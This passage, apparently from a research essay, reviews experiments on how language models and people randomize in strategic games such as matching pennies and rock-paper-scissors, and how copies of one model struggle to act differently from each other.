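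As mismatcher at k = 8, a model should pick heads 12.5 percent of the time. Gemini never picked heads, Qwen picked it 1.6 percent of the time, and Nemotron picked it 46.9 percent of the time, again mostly by taking the first letter. Gemma (14.7 percent) and Haiku (16.7 percent) came close to the right frequency without trying to randomize. Of the replies Foster read, those that chose tails usually argued that tails has more weight in equilibrium, and those that chose heads argued that heads would earn more for the two players together. Random token sampling seems to have determined which argument the model wrote, which makes its choice as hard for an opponent to predict as the flip of a biased coin.

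Foster read 68 replies. All 28 from Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single pick. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

This may not be a mistake, since even an ideally rational player has little reason to choose at random unless its opponent might predict its choice. But an opponent that can run the same model has a good chance of predicting it.

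Gemini's reasoning also differed by role. As matcher, it usually judged that a mismatcher would pick heads often enough to make heads worthwhile. As mismatcher, it expected the matcher to try for the big prize and always picked tails when k was 4 or 8. So as matcher, Gemini was wrong about how it would play as mismatcher.

How a prompt describes a game also affects whether a model looks for a mix. In another uneven version of matching pennies, Yang and Zhang found that five models could work out the right mix but didn't play it. When Yang and Zhang presented a similar game as a story about a start-up and a larger rival, the models were much less likely to look for an equilibrium and tried to out-guess the rival instead.

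### What a random number generator repairs

Foster then repeated both tests, giving the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could decide whether to use the tool and what to do with the number, but they could not see the seeds.

In the task with prescribed probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time, and the average gap fell to 3 points or less for all six, about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size. In the game, where the prompt gave no probabilities and didn't suggest randomizing, the results were mixed. The table shows each figure without the tool and then with it, with gaps in percentage points.

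| Model | Gap from prescribed odds | Gap from equilibrium in the game | Declined the tool when k was 4 or 8 | Opponent's gain in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 16.8 → 2.1 | 17.3 → 2.2 | 1% | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 15% | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Nemotron | 18.7 → 1.0 | 25.2 → 5.4 | 6% | 56.2% → 13.7% |
| Qwen | 18.4 → 1.4 | 22.2 → 8.5 | 38% | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemini | 15.5 → 3.0 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 38% | 15.9% → 6.6% |
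| Gemma | 17.6 → 0.9 | 18.5 → 19.1 | 93% | 24.1% → 11.1% |

To measure the opponent's gain, Foster split each prompt's replies into two random halves, used one half to choose the opponent's best fixed pick, and calculated that pick's payoff against the other half. The gain is the percentage by which that payoff exceeds the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes. With the tool available, opponents still gained about 4 to 14 percent against four of the six models.

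For Haiku and Luna, the gains were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For Luna, this may only be because the sample was smaller. Its estimated gain of 3.7 percent is almost the same as Qwen's 3.9 percent, but Qwen gave four times as many replies.

Gemma and Nemotron remained exploitable for different reasons. Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of decisions at k = 2, where the two options look alike, but in only 7 percent when a bigger prize was available. Nemotron nearly always used the tool but chose the wrong odds. As the mismatcher at k = 8, it picked heads 30.6 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent. A matcher who always picks heads against that mix earns an average of 3.14 (8 × 0.306 + 0.694), compared with 1.875 in equilibrium. This setting accounts for most of the opponent's average gain against Nemotron.

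Gemini's errors were less damaging. As mismatcher, it still picked tails almost every time when k was 4 or 8, which is far from equilibrium. But a matcher who replies with tails earns only 2, compared with 1.75 or 1.875 in equilibrium. How far a player's mix is from equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to how much an opponent can win.

The tool helps a model carry out a mix, but doesn't help it choose the right one. Foster recommends that people who know the right mix state it in the prompt and supply the tool. People who don't know it could ask the model to calculate the probabilities and have ordinary code make the draw. That should help a model like Gemma, which often calculates the mix correctly and then doesn't use it, but if the model made a mistake in the calculation, the code would draw from the wrong mix.

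Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, studied the decision to randomize on its own, using five older models. (This is a different Yang from the co-author of *Failure to Mix*.) The models played a game in which each player has seven horses of different speeds and races them one at a time. Picking the next horse at random is an equilibrium. Before every race, the system privately gave each model a randomly chosen horse that it could use or ignore.

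The two weaker models mostly ignored the suggestion, even when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium. The three stronger models followed it much more often when the prompt said this, particularly against each other. Against weaker models, they tended to choose their own horses, and won. This was sensible because playing randomly would give up the chance to exploit an opponent who always sends out its fastest horse first.

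### Repeated games and deployed agents

Each of Foster's game decisions took place in a new conversation, with no past rounds to consider. A deployed agent usually has a history with its opponent, and repeated-game experiments show that this history can make the agent predictable in other ways.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four older open models on 50 rounds of matching pennies. The prompt included every past round and the fact that the equilibrium was 50/50. The smallest model drifted towards one face. The three larger ones showed each face about half the time, but by alternating, as most of Foster's models did when shown their past choices. In a version with the temperature at zero, two of the models alternated in step with copies of themselves, and the mismatcher lost all 50 rounds without breaking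 the pattern.

The four models also played 12 randomly generated games whose only equilibrium was mixed. With ordinary sampling, no model came close to the equilibrium frequencies in any game.

The "circuit" in the paper's title is a pattern of activity inside the smallest model that affects whether it cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could control the model's choices in that game by strengthening or weakening the circuit, but they couldn't do so in matching pennies, so it doesn't explain these failures to carry out a mix. The biased odds that Jang and colleagues measured are a better explanation.

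*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six older models with people in repeated rock-paper-scissors. In 63 of 126 runs, a model's next move depended on whether it had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 people, so the models were somewhat more predictable in this respect.

The models were also less reliable than people at exploiting predictable opponents. One program repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that would beat its last one. The models beat it by an average of 4.5 wins, and people beat it by 2. A second program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one would beat. People beat that program by 6.4 wins, but the models lost to it by the same margin. This rule was just as fixed as the first, so an opponent that learned it could have won almost every round.

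An agent's history could also make it harder to predict. Two agents that run the same model may have different instructions, notes and past conversations, and small details of a prompt sometimes change what a model chooses. An opponent who can't see those details may not be able to guess their effect. But when one option offered a clearly bigger prize, most of the reasoning models Foster tested chose much the same way however the prompt labelled and ordered the options, so an agent can't count on such details to hide its choice.

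The opponent in Foster's calculation had the unusual advantage of seeing 5 to 20 replies to the exact prompt it was about to face. Foster leaves open whether a real opponent could learn as much from an agent whose prompts keep changing. The prompts also described the rival only as "another participant" in a one-time decision, which gave the models little reason to avoid being predictable. An agent that knows its rival runs the same model has a much better reason to use a random number generator, but these prompts don't test whether it would.

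## Whether copies of one language model can act differently from each other

A language model with strong habits may still surprise an opponent that doesn't know them, but a copy of the model has the same habits and so may be able to predict it. How much this matters depends on whether copies can drop a shared habit when they would gain by acting differently. If they can't, copies will be predictable to each other in many contests, however much they have at stake.

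Two copies that receive the same prompt use the same probabilities, but the software draws each copy's tokens separately. If the model gives answer k with probability p_k, both copies give that answer with probability p_k², so they agree at a rate of

Σ p_k²,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The rate is lowest when all K answers are equally likely, and it is then 1/K. With two options, copies that see the same prompt therefore match at least half the time, whatever their training. Any shared bias raises the match rate, which can help a matcher but never a mismatcher.

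A shared bias can also produce action correlation over a series of prompts, even though the software makes each draw separately. Suppose both copies choose heads with 90 percent probability on half the prompts and tails with 90 percent probability on the other half. Each copy then shows heads half the time overall, but the two match in 82 percent of rounds, as often as two players who both show heads 90 percent of the time.

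### Rewards for agreeing and for differing

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies can change how often they agree. They asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a month. In the picking arm, any valid answer would do. In the coordination arm, a subject earned a reward for giving the same answer as another subject of the same type, and in the divergence arm for giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times per arm, with no memory of its other answers.

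The table shows agreement rates, meaning how often two independent agents gave the same answer.

| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Ballestero and colleagues divide it into two parts. Primary monoculture is the similarity agents show when there is no reward for matching or differing, which the picking arm measures. Strategic monoculture is the similarity that results when agents adjust to such a reward, measured as the change from the picking arm to either of the other two arms.

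When differing was rewarded, the copies' agreement fell from 58 to 27 percent, with declines in 15 of the 16 models. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, whose copies agreed 92 percent of the time in the picking arm and 93 percent in the divergence arm. Copies of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B agreed least in the divergence arm, at 11 or 12 percent. People reduced their agreement more than the copies did, by about 70 percent compared with about half. Model pairs that agreed more often without a reward also tended to agree more often when differing was rewarded.

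The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, since no two people are copies. Two different models agreed 8 percent of the time in the divergence arm, which is much closer to the human figure. So most of the copies' difficulty comes from being paired with the same model, though models from different developers are still somewhat similar. The answers date from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

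In their written reasoning, the models usually concluded, correctly, that they should avoid obvious answers and name something obscure. But two copies that avoid the obvious answer tend to choose the same less obvious one. When differing was rewarded, 30 percent of the models' answers to the question about months were September, and 20 percent of their geometric shapes were pentagons. People's most common answers were February, at 17 percent, and triangle, at 16 percent.

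Ballestero and colleagues make two theoretical observations that fit these results. The first is that agents who can't communicate can easily give different answers if they are dissimilar enough or can randomize reliably. The second is that agents who tend to answer alike can match without effort, so similarity helps when the goal is to match and hurts when the goal is to differ. Randomizing is also a more reliable way to differ when there are more options. A player who chooses uniformly at random among n answers differs from any other player with probability (n − 1)/n, even if the other player is trying to match. With 12 months to choose from, that probability is 92 percent, compared with 50 percent in matching pennies, which has two options.

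### Making copies less alike

The models might have agreed so often because they could produce only a few answers. To check, Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of the models to list 100 valid answers to each question, or all of them for letters and months, and then to choose one from the list at random. Most of the lists were nearly complete. Copies that used this method agreed 12 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the same 14 models in the divergence arm.

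The models could therefore have done much better. The method may help partly because the software also draws the list's tokens at random, so two copies can write their lists in different orders and may give different answers even if both choose the 42nd item. When one copy used a list and the other answered in its usual way, they agreed only 4 percent of the time, because they were following different procedures.

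Other changes helped less:

- **Temperature.** The highest setting lowered agreement in all three arms, so it helped copies differ but made them worse at matching. Copies still agreed more often than people when differing paid.
- **Personas.** Each model played 50 characters based on the age, occupation, education and other traits of real participants. This brought copies closer to the human results, but they still agreed more often than people did. Between different models, personas made matching harder without making differing any easier.
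- **Information about the other player.** When the prompt said that the other player was an identical copy, agreement in the divergence arm fell by only 2 percentage points. When it said "another person", agreement rose by about 1 point.

The word "copy" in the prompt had only a small effect, although a model that knows it faces a copy of itself could work out that the copy will also think of any obscure answer it comes up with, so only a random choice will help. The models did write more about randomizing when the prompt mentioned a copy. But they had no random number to use, so they still had to make up a choice, and copies tend to make up the same ones.

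### Games against a declared copy

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that every other player was running the same model, and collected about 53,000 one-round games without communication. In the two-player games, each copy stated a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the pair's expected joint payoff from these probabilities. A model's score therefore doesn't suffer if it states good probabilities but can't choose actions at those rates.

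A score of 0 means the pair did as well as it would in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy. The best possible joint result scores 1 and the worst scores −1. Anti-coordination games, in which both players gain by choosing different actions, were the hardest of the seven types. Several models with public weights, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5.

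Suppose such a game has two actions and pays each player 1 for differing and 0 for matching. Two coin tossers differ half the time, which corresponds to a score of 0. A score of −0.5 means the copies differ only a quarter of the time, as they would if each gave the same action a probability of about 85 percent. These models did worse than coin tossers, even though they could have matched them by writing down 50/50.

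Chicken adds some conflict, because each player wants to hold firm while the other gives way, but if both hold firm they get the worst result. Scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.76, and most were near zero. The score measures only the joint payoff, so it doesn't show whether one copy did better than the other.

The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better in both types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in each. These scores are too high to come from random choice alone, because copies that share one set of probabilities can't reliably choose different actions. Their prompts must therefore have differed in some way. The most likely difference is their labels, since they were queried as Player 1 and Player 2, and copies that know their player numbers can follow a rule that makes them choose differently every time.

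### Why predicting a copy doesn't help

An agent that wants to act differently from another might try to predict the other's choice and avoid it. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested this with two agents running the same Qwen model. The agents had ten steps to clear eight targets. In each step, they chose targets at the same time, without exchanging messages. In one version of the task, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in another, only if both did.

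Agents told to predict their teammate's choice were right more than 90 percent of the time when they had to choose the same target, but only about 30 percent of the time when they had to choose different ones. An agent that predicts its copy repeats its own reasoning, so it predicts the target it was already inclined to choose. As with introspection in matching pennies, the agent can identify its copy's first inclination this way, but not what the copy will choose after making its own prediction.

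Predicting still raised the success rate from 41 to 73 percent when the agents had to divide the targets. Random token draws sometimes led the two agents to different predictions, and any difference helped, even if both predictions were wrong. These differences also lowered the success rate from 97 to 87 percent when the agents had to choose the same target.

### Labels, lists and shared random numbers

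Yuan and colleagues propose that agents should use what both can see to work out how to divide the targets, instead of predicting each other. Each agent then takes the share that matches its label. The table shows how often agents using this method managed to divide the eight targets.

| What told the agents apart | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| The labels A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% |
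| The labels leader and follower | 100% | 99.3% |

A one-bit difference between the agents, the label of leader or follower, was enough if they used it. Agents that had the labels but reasoned in the ordinary way scored only 41 percent. The first row is what we would expect at a temperature of zero from Angluin's theorem about identical deterministic processors.

Under the rules of the task, randomness appears able to take the place of a difference between the agents, although Yuan and colleagues conclude from the weak effect of temperature that it can't. Two agents that chose uniformly at random among the remaining targets would collide with probability 1/8 when eight were left, 1/6 when six were left, 1/4 when four were left, and 1/2 when two were left. They would finish within ten steps about 98 percent of the time, almost as often as agents with labels. The identical agents failed at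 a temperature of 1 because their choices were still far from uniform.

A difference in what the agents see can also separate them. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the order in which one agent saw the targets, success at dividing the targets rose from 41 to 95 percent for agents that reasoned in the ordinary way. Success at choosing the same target fell from 97 percent to zero. The agents had mostly been choosing whatever stood out in their own list, usually the first item. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues noticed a similar habit in games that reward matching (*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026). The model gpt-oss-120B often wrote long arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option, and more reasoning did not clearly improve its results.

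Copies can also start to act differently over several rounds. In *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025), agents arranged in a ring each chose one of two colours, with the goal of differing from their neighbours. Copies of the small model GPT-4.1 Nano kept switching together and made almost no progress. Copies of OpenAI's o3 identified this pattern in their shared history, and some began to wait a turn before switching, which ended the repeated simultaneous switches. In a short extra test, GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that used the agents' ID numbers to decide which of them should switch.

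Developers can also train agents to create a difference between themselves when their situation doesn't provide one. Patil and colleagues built a system in which agents show each other random numbers that determine their ranking. Each agent ignores information about those ranked below it, so copies with identical weights process different information and can learn to take different roles. If two agents each draw k random bits, the method fails only when their bits are identical, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a thousand for ten bits.

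The ranking is essential. When Patil and colleagues replaced it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, success fell to 50 percent in the game that pays two agents only for choosing different actions.

### When only one player wants to differ

In most of these games, both players gain by differing. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two employers whose AI agents each study either applicants' CVs or their letters. If the agents study different material, 73 percent of each firm's workers are highly productive, compared with 69 percent if they study the same material. In matching pennies, by contrast, one player wants to match the other, so these experiments support conclusions about contests only indirectly.

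Some ways of getting copies to choose differently fail when one player wants to match. A rule such as "the leader shows heads and the follower shows tails" works for two partners, but a matcher that knows the rule will show the side it assigns to the mismatcher. Random numbers fail in the same way if the agents reveal them to each other before choosing. A private random choice still works, while differences in list order protect a mismatcher only as long as its rival can't see or guess the order.

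Copies that know their roles in matching pennies also receive different prompts, so they may pick heads with different probabilities, and their habits can favour either player. In Foster's game with the largest prize for matching on heads, Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly always picked heads as matcher and never picked it as mismatcher. Pairing those replies would have given the mismatcher a win in at least 95 percent of rounds and the matcher about 1 per round, instead of its expected 1.875 in equilibrium.

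These copies would have acted differently almost every time and still been easy to predict. This is only an estimate, because Foster didn't pair the replies and the prompts didn't mention copies. Foster warns that an opponent who learns one agent's habits may be able to use them against other agents running the same model.

Few studies have directly tested copies playing matching pennies against each other. Sinishaw and colleagues included the game but did not score it, because its payoffs always add up to the same total. In the experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the copies that alternated in step ran at a temperature of zero, so no random draws could have made them act differently.

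In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested copies in a competition with more players. In their minority game, 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides without communicating. Agents on the less popular side gain a point and the others lose one, so at most five can win each round. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All could see which side had won recent rounds, but none knew which model the others were running.

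A stronger model can profit by noticing which side the weaker agents favour and choosing the other. Suppose each weaker agent picks the favoured side with probability 1/2 + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. If a fraction f of the agents run the stronger model, the average push towards the favoured side is

2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

This is zero when the stronger agents' share of the population is f = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1). Above that share, they tend to make their own choice the majority one and lose. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is a quarter of the population.

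The results broadly followed this pattern, though the experiment was small. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a slight and uncertain advantage over the weaker agents. Two or three had none, and six did worse than the weaker agents. Six copies that all choose the same side will always lose, whether or not they are reacting to the other players, because six of 11 is a majority. In a control, agents that shared a rule unrelated to the crowd's behaviour showed the same reversal.

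*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple rules.

Chong and colleagues then gave each agent a private random number in every round, but this did not restore the stronger model's advantage. In the logs, few of the agents' choices followed the number. In theory, the random numbers could have helped. If each stronger agent replaces a fraction r of its choices with fair coin tosses, its push shrinks to (1 − r)(2q − 1). In the example above, six such agents out of 11 would avoid the reversal if they tossed coins for more than about 72 percent of their choices.

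The prompt let agents use the number however they liked or ignore it. Foster's models almost always used a random number when the prompt stated the odds, so clearer instructions might have helped here too. The right amount of randomness also depends on how many competitors run the same model, which these agents could not determine at the start.

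## Human players who imitate their opponents

Two people's choices can be correlated even though they don't run the same program, because one may copy the other's movements without meaning to. Psychologists call this automatic imitation. Seeing an action makes a person more likely to perform it, even if the action has nothing to do with the task. In most experiments on imitation, copying does people little or no harm, so they have no reason to resist it. In a contest, they may have a reason, and researchers can use their scores to measure how much copying puts them at a disadvantage.

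### Rock-paper-scissors with blindfolds

Cook, Bird and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic imitation in a strategic context*, divided 45 people into groups of three, in which two played rock-paper-scissors and the third umpired. Each pair played 60 rounds: 20 with one player blindfolded, 20 with the other, and 20 with both. After every round, the umpire told blindfolded players what their opponent had thrown. Players had to throw on a count of three, but one often moved a fraction of a second early, which gave a sighted opponent a glimpse of the throw.

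A blindfolded player can't copy, so the pairs in which both players were blindfolded are the baseline. They drew 33.3 percent of their rounds, the rate expected by chance. Pairs in which one player could see drew 36.3 percent, or about 50 extra draws in roughly 1,680 rounds. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), in a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction. Players who could see copied scissors most, rock less and paper hardly at all.

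Sighted players won 31.3 percent of rounds and their blindfolded opponents won 32.4 percent, so being able to see didn't help players win. But copying didn't hurt their results much either. A draw gives each player zero, the value of the game, just as it does when two copies of a program play in the same role. A player who copies in some rounds and throws at random in the rest therefore still averages zero.

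To find out how often copying was possible, Cook and colleagues filmed four more pairs. The blindfolded player moved at least 200 milliseconds early, the minimum time that automatic imitation needs, in 17.2 percent of rounds. Suppose a sighted player copies in a fraction q of all rounds and otherwise draws at the chance rate. The draw rate is then

q + (1 − q)/3.

A rate of 36.3 percent gives a q of about 4.5 percent. On this estimate, sighted players copied their opponents in about a quarter of the rounds in which they had time to.

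### Matching pennies with open and closed hands

Cook's players had very little reason to avoid draws. The winner of a 60-round match received £2.50 and a tied match paid nothing, so drawn rounds cost money only if they left the whole match tied. Belot, Crawford and Heyes (2013) calculated in *Players of Matching Pennies automatically imitate opponents' gestures against strong incentives* that the best response to the gestures a player saw was worth little more than a penny per match.

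They therefore ran a similar experiment with matching pennies, using 54 students at Oxford. Instead of picking heads or tails, each player either opened or closed a hand on a count of three, starting from a neutral position. Every win paid 10p. The two players took turns wearing a blindfold, so one was always blindfolded. Copying helped sighted matchers and hurt sighted mismatchers, so comparing the two groups can separate deliberate from automatic copying.

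| Sighted player | Match rate | Sighted player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher | 52.13% | 0.521 |
| Mismatcher | 50.69% | 0.493 |

Sighted mismatchers averaged 0.007 less per round than the value of the game, and their blindfolded opponents gained that amount. Over 2,160 rounds, this comes to about 15 extra losses, or £1.50 across all the students.

The sighted mismatchers are the only players in this experiment who could show copying against a player's own interest, and an excess as small as theirs could easily arise by chance (p = 0.29). Belot and colleagues base their case on two further analyses. In the first, p is the fraction of rounds in which the sighted player has time to respond deliberately, and q is the fraction in which there is time only for an automatic response. Deliberate responses always win, automatic ones always copy, and the rest are random. The match rates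 are then:

- sighted matcher: 1/2 + p/2 + q/2
- sighted mismatcher: 1/2 − p/2 + q/2

The difference between the two observed match rates gives p = 1.44 percent, which makes q 2.82 percent. Automatic copying would then be about twice as common as deliberate responses. But this calculation ignores sampling error, which alone would produce a difference of about that size between the match rates.

The second analysis splits each block of 20 rounds in half. In the first ten rounds, sighted players tended to copy their opponents in both roles. In the last ten, they copied more as matchers than as mismatchers. Belot and colleagues suggest that players learned to resist copying, perhaps by looking away when they needed to differ. The researchers call their results "truly compelling evidence" of automatic imitation, which seems too strong. The automatic effect in this analysis was not statistically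 significant over the whole sample and appeared only after they divided the data. Their tests again counted only differences in the predicted direction.

They also overstate the incentives, putting the gain from responding well at £1.38 per match and £11.01 over a student's whole session. But a student played only 160 rounds, and winning all of them would have paid just £8 more than winning half. The £1.38 is the total for all 160 rounds, since 17.2 percent of 160 is about 27.5 rounds, each worth an extra 5p. The incentive per round was about 40 times that in Cook's experiment, rather than more than 100 times.

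People responded to what they saw at almost the same rate in both experiments. The rate was 4.26 percent in Belot and colleagues' experiment (the sum of p and q) and 4.5 percent in Cook's (calculated from the draws). Belot and colleagues instead compare their figure with Cook's 17.2 percent and infer that their own players moved more nearly simultaneously. But the 17.2 percent measures opportunities to copy, so the two figures aren't comparable.

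### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Is there evidence for automatic imitation in a strategic context?*, Aczel, Bago and Foldes (2012) repeated the rock-paper-scissors experiment with twice as many people. They found no more draws when one player could see than when neither could, and they criticized the original analysis.

Belot and colleagues replied that, unlike Cook's players, those in the new experiment threw scissors more often than the other gestures and had to move their fists up and down in time with the umpire's count. The shared rhythm probably kept them better synchronized, which would have left fewer chances to copy. This defence is reasonable because a player can only copy a throw that comes early. But if it is right, players can remove the correlation by keeping time.

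Aczel, Kekecs and colleagues (2015), in *An empirical analysis of the methodology of automatic imitation research*, filmed players to measure the delay in each round. More than 80 percent of the data was irrelevant to automatic imitation, much as Cook's own film would suggest. After removing the irrelevant rounds, they found no imitation, overall or in any range of delays.

This result is more damaging than the first failure because filtering should make a real effect much easier to see. In matching pennies, if sighted players copy in a quarter of the rounds in which they have time, the two players' choices should match in about 62 percent of the filtered rounds, compared with the 51 or 52 percent found in unfiltered data. The films also showed that earlier gestures influenced players' choices, which can bias a comparison of match rates.

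In *Stimulus-Response Compatibility Effect*, Ito (2017) tried to repeat Cook's experiment with 42 people in Japan and found no imitation either. These experiments leave it doubtful whether people copy an opponent's gesture at all, and if they do, the effect is small.

The evidence that competitors copy each other's movements is better. In *Unintended imitation affects success in a competitive game* (2013), Naber, Pashkam and Nakayama had pairs race for money to hit targets on a large touchscreen. The players' reaction times and movements were highly correlated. This imitation depended on seeing the opponent, and it lowered scores. But these players were trying to be fast and did not need to keep any choice secret from their opponents.

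Watching an opponent can also reveal a choice before the opponent finishes the gesture. Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, recorded the movements of 38 pairs who each played 300 games of rock-paper-scissors. A statistical model that used only wrist movements identified the coming throw 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. Choosing the throw with a private coin wouldn't prevent this, because the player's wrist movements can still reveal the result.

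The players didn't seem to benefit from these cues. Keck and colleagues looked at rounds in which the opponent's movement pointed to one reply and a model that learned from past wins and losses pointed to another. Excluding draws, players won 42.7 percent of these rounds when their throw fitted the movement and 60.6 percent when it fitted the learning model. The evidence is indirect because nobody asked the players what they had noticed.

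### How well people randomize

A player who can't see the opponent may still be predictable from past rounds. In the brain-imaging paper *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal* (2026), 46 people playing rock-paper-scissors repeated their previous gesture 27.4 percent of the time, compared with the third expected from random play. If the other two gestures are equally likely, at 36.3 percent each, an opponent does best by throwing whatever the player's last gesture would have beaten, such as scissors after rock. Scissors beats paper 36.3 percent of the time and loses to another rock 27.4 percent of the time, so the opponent gains about 9 more wins than losses per 100 rounds.

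People's next move can also depend on how the last round ended. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016) had people play against a computer that chose at random. After a loss, players tended to switch to the gesture that their last one beats, and after a draw, to the gesture that beats their last one.

But *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (2022) found that people played roughly randomly, on average, against opponents that nobody could exploit. Players with the expected biases were no more common than players without them. The tests covered only certain kinds of pattern, so some players may have been predictable in other ways. The paper also cites work by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu in which people randomized better in a competitive game that rewarded randomness.

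Averages over many people can also be misleading. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* describes Goeree and Holt's experiment, in which 50 people played single rounds against random opponents. In ordinary matching pennies, they split almost evenly between the two options. But when one option offered the biggest prize, nearly all the matchers chose it, and when the biggest prize was attached to the other option, 92 percent chose that one. The even split in the ordinary game could therefore have come from a crowd like Osborne's, in which people had different favourites.

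In 1987, the game theorist Barry O'Neill designed a card game to test randomizing more directly. Each player secretly chooses an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player wins if both show jokers or if they show two different number cards, and the second player wins otherwise. If the second player shows the joker with probability j and the number cards equally often, the first player wins with probability j by showing the joker and (2/3)(1 − j) by showing a number card. These are equal at j = 2/5. The same calculation gives 2/5 for the first player, so in equilibrium each shows the joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent, and the first player wins 40 percent of rounds.

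O'Neill's pairs came close to this, with the first players winning about 41 percent of rounds. In 1990, the economists James Brown and Robert Rosenthal re-analysed the same data and found that many individuals' choices depended on earlier rounds, so an opponent who kept a record could have predicted some of them.

Professionals have more practice and more at stake. In equilibrium, a tennis player who mixes serves to the left and to the right should win equally often with each, because otherwise the player could win more by serving more often to the better side. In 2001, the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top professionals won about equally often with each, but switched sides too often for their serves to be random. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found in 2003 that professional footballers taking penalties scored about equally often with each direction, and that their past kicks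 didn't predict their next one. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later re-tested the tennis result on nearly half a million serves. Men's win rates were very close to the theory's prediction and women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players came closer than lower-ranked ones.

### Shared habits without sight

Shared habits had at most a small effect on how often the blindfolded pairs in Cook's experiment made the same pick. If both players tended to switch in the same way after a draw, for example, they should have drawn again more often than chance predicts. These pairs drew 33.3 percent of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

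This is expected if the habits are mild. By the formula used for copies of a model, if two players both choose one gesture 40 percent of the time and each of the others 30 percent of the time, they draw 34 percent of the time, less than one percentage point above chance. Two copies of a language model that choose one gesture 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time would draw 81.5 percent of the time. People also seem to have less in common than copies do, since they gave the same answers to open questions far less often in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues.

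However, Cook's experiment was too small to be conclusive. The draw rate among blindfolded pairs varied enough between groups that the true rate could be about three percentage points above chance, as large as the effect Cook attributed to imitation.

Even if the imitation effect is real, it is a poor model for copies of a program. A person who imitates is reacting to a gesture that has already begun, so a blindfold, a screen or better timing prevents it. Copies that reason alike will match even if neither sees the other's pick. Imitation would still show that a correlation can persist when it loses a player money, but the players who could see their opponents and won by mismatching provide only weak evidence of this, and their losses seem to have shrunk with practice.

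To study shared reasoning in people, an experimenter would have to blindfold both players and vary how alike they are, perhaps by comparing twins or old friends with strangers. Cook and Belot both assigned people to groups at random rather than by how alike they were.

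## Several copies against a common opponent

Copies of an agent can be on the same side against an outsider. For example, a firm might have a thousand copies of one model bargain with the same supplier. Correlation can help the copies if they need to act together without the outsider knowing what they will do, but it can also hurt them, because an outsider who studies one copy learns about all of them.

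### Two copies and an enemy

*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) introduced a small game that shows how correlation can help. The forum post *Cached correlated randomization* retells it with two copies of Alice, who each choose one of two coffee shops without communicating. Bob also chooses a shop, and he wants Alice's score to be as low as possible. She scores 5 if her copies meet without Bob, 4 if he is there too, and 0 if they miss each other.

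| Plan | Chance the copies meet | Chance Bob is there if they meet | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy tosses its own coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.25 |
| Both go to a shop Bob can predict | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Both follow one coin that Bob can't see | 1 | 1/2 | 4.5 |

Private coins protect a mismatcher from its own copy, but here they are the worst of the three plans because the copies' choices fail to match half the time. The copies need shared randomness that Bob can't see, so that their choices are correlated with each other but not with his.

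They also need to agree almost every time. If they meet in a fraction m of rounds and are equally likely to meet at either shop, they average 4.5m. That beats the 4 they would get at a known meeting place only if m is above 8/9, or about 89 percent.

### Why the game has no equilibrium

Suppose the copies have no shared randomness. They run the same code and see the same things, so each goes to the first shop with the same probability p. If Bob goes there with probability b, Alice's average score is

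(5 − b)p² + (4 + b)(1 − p)².

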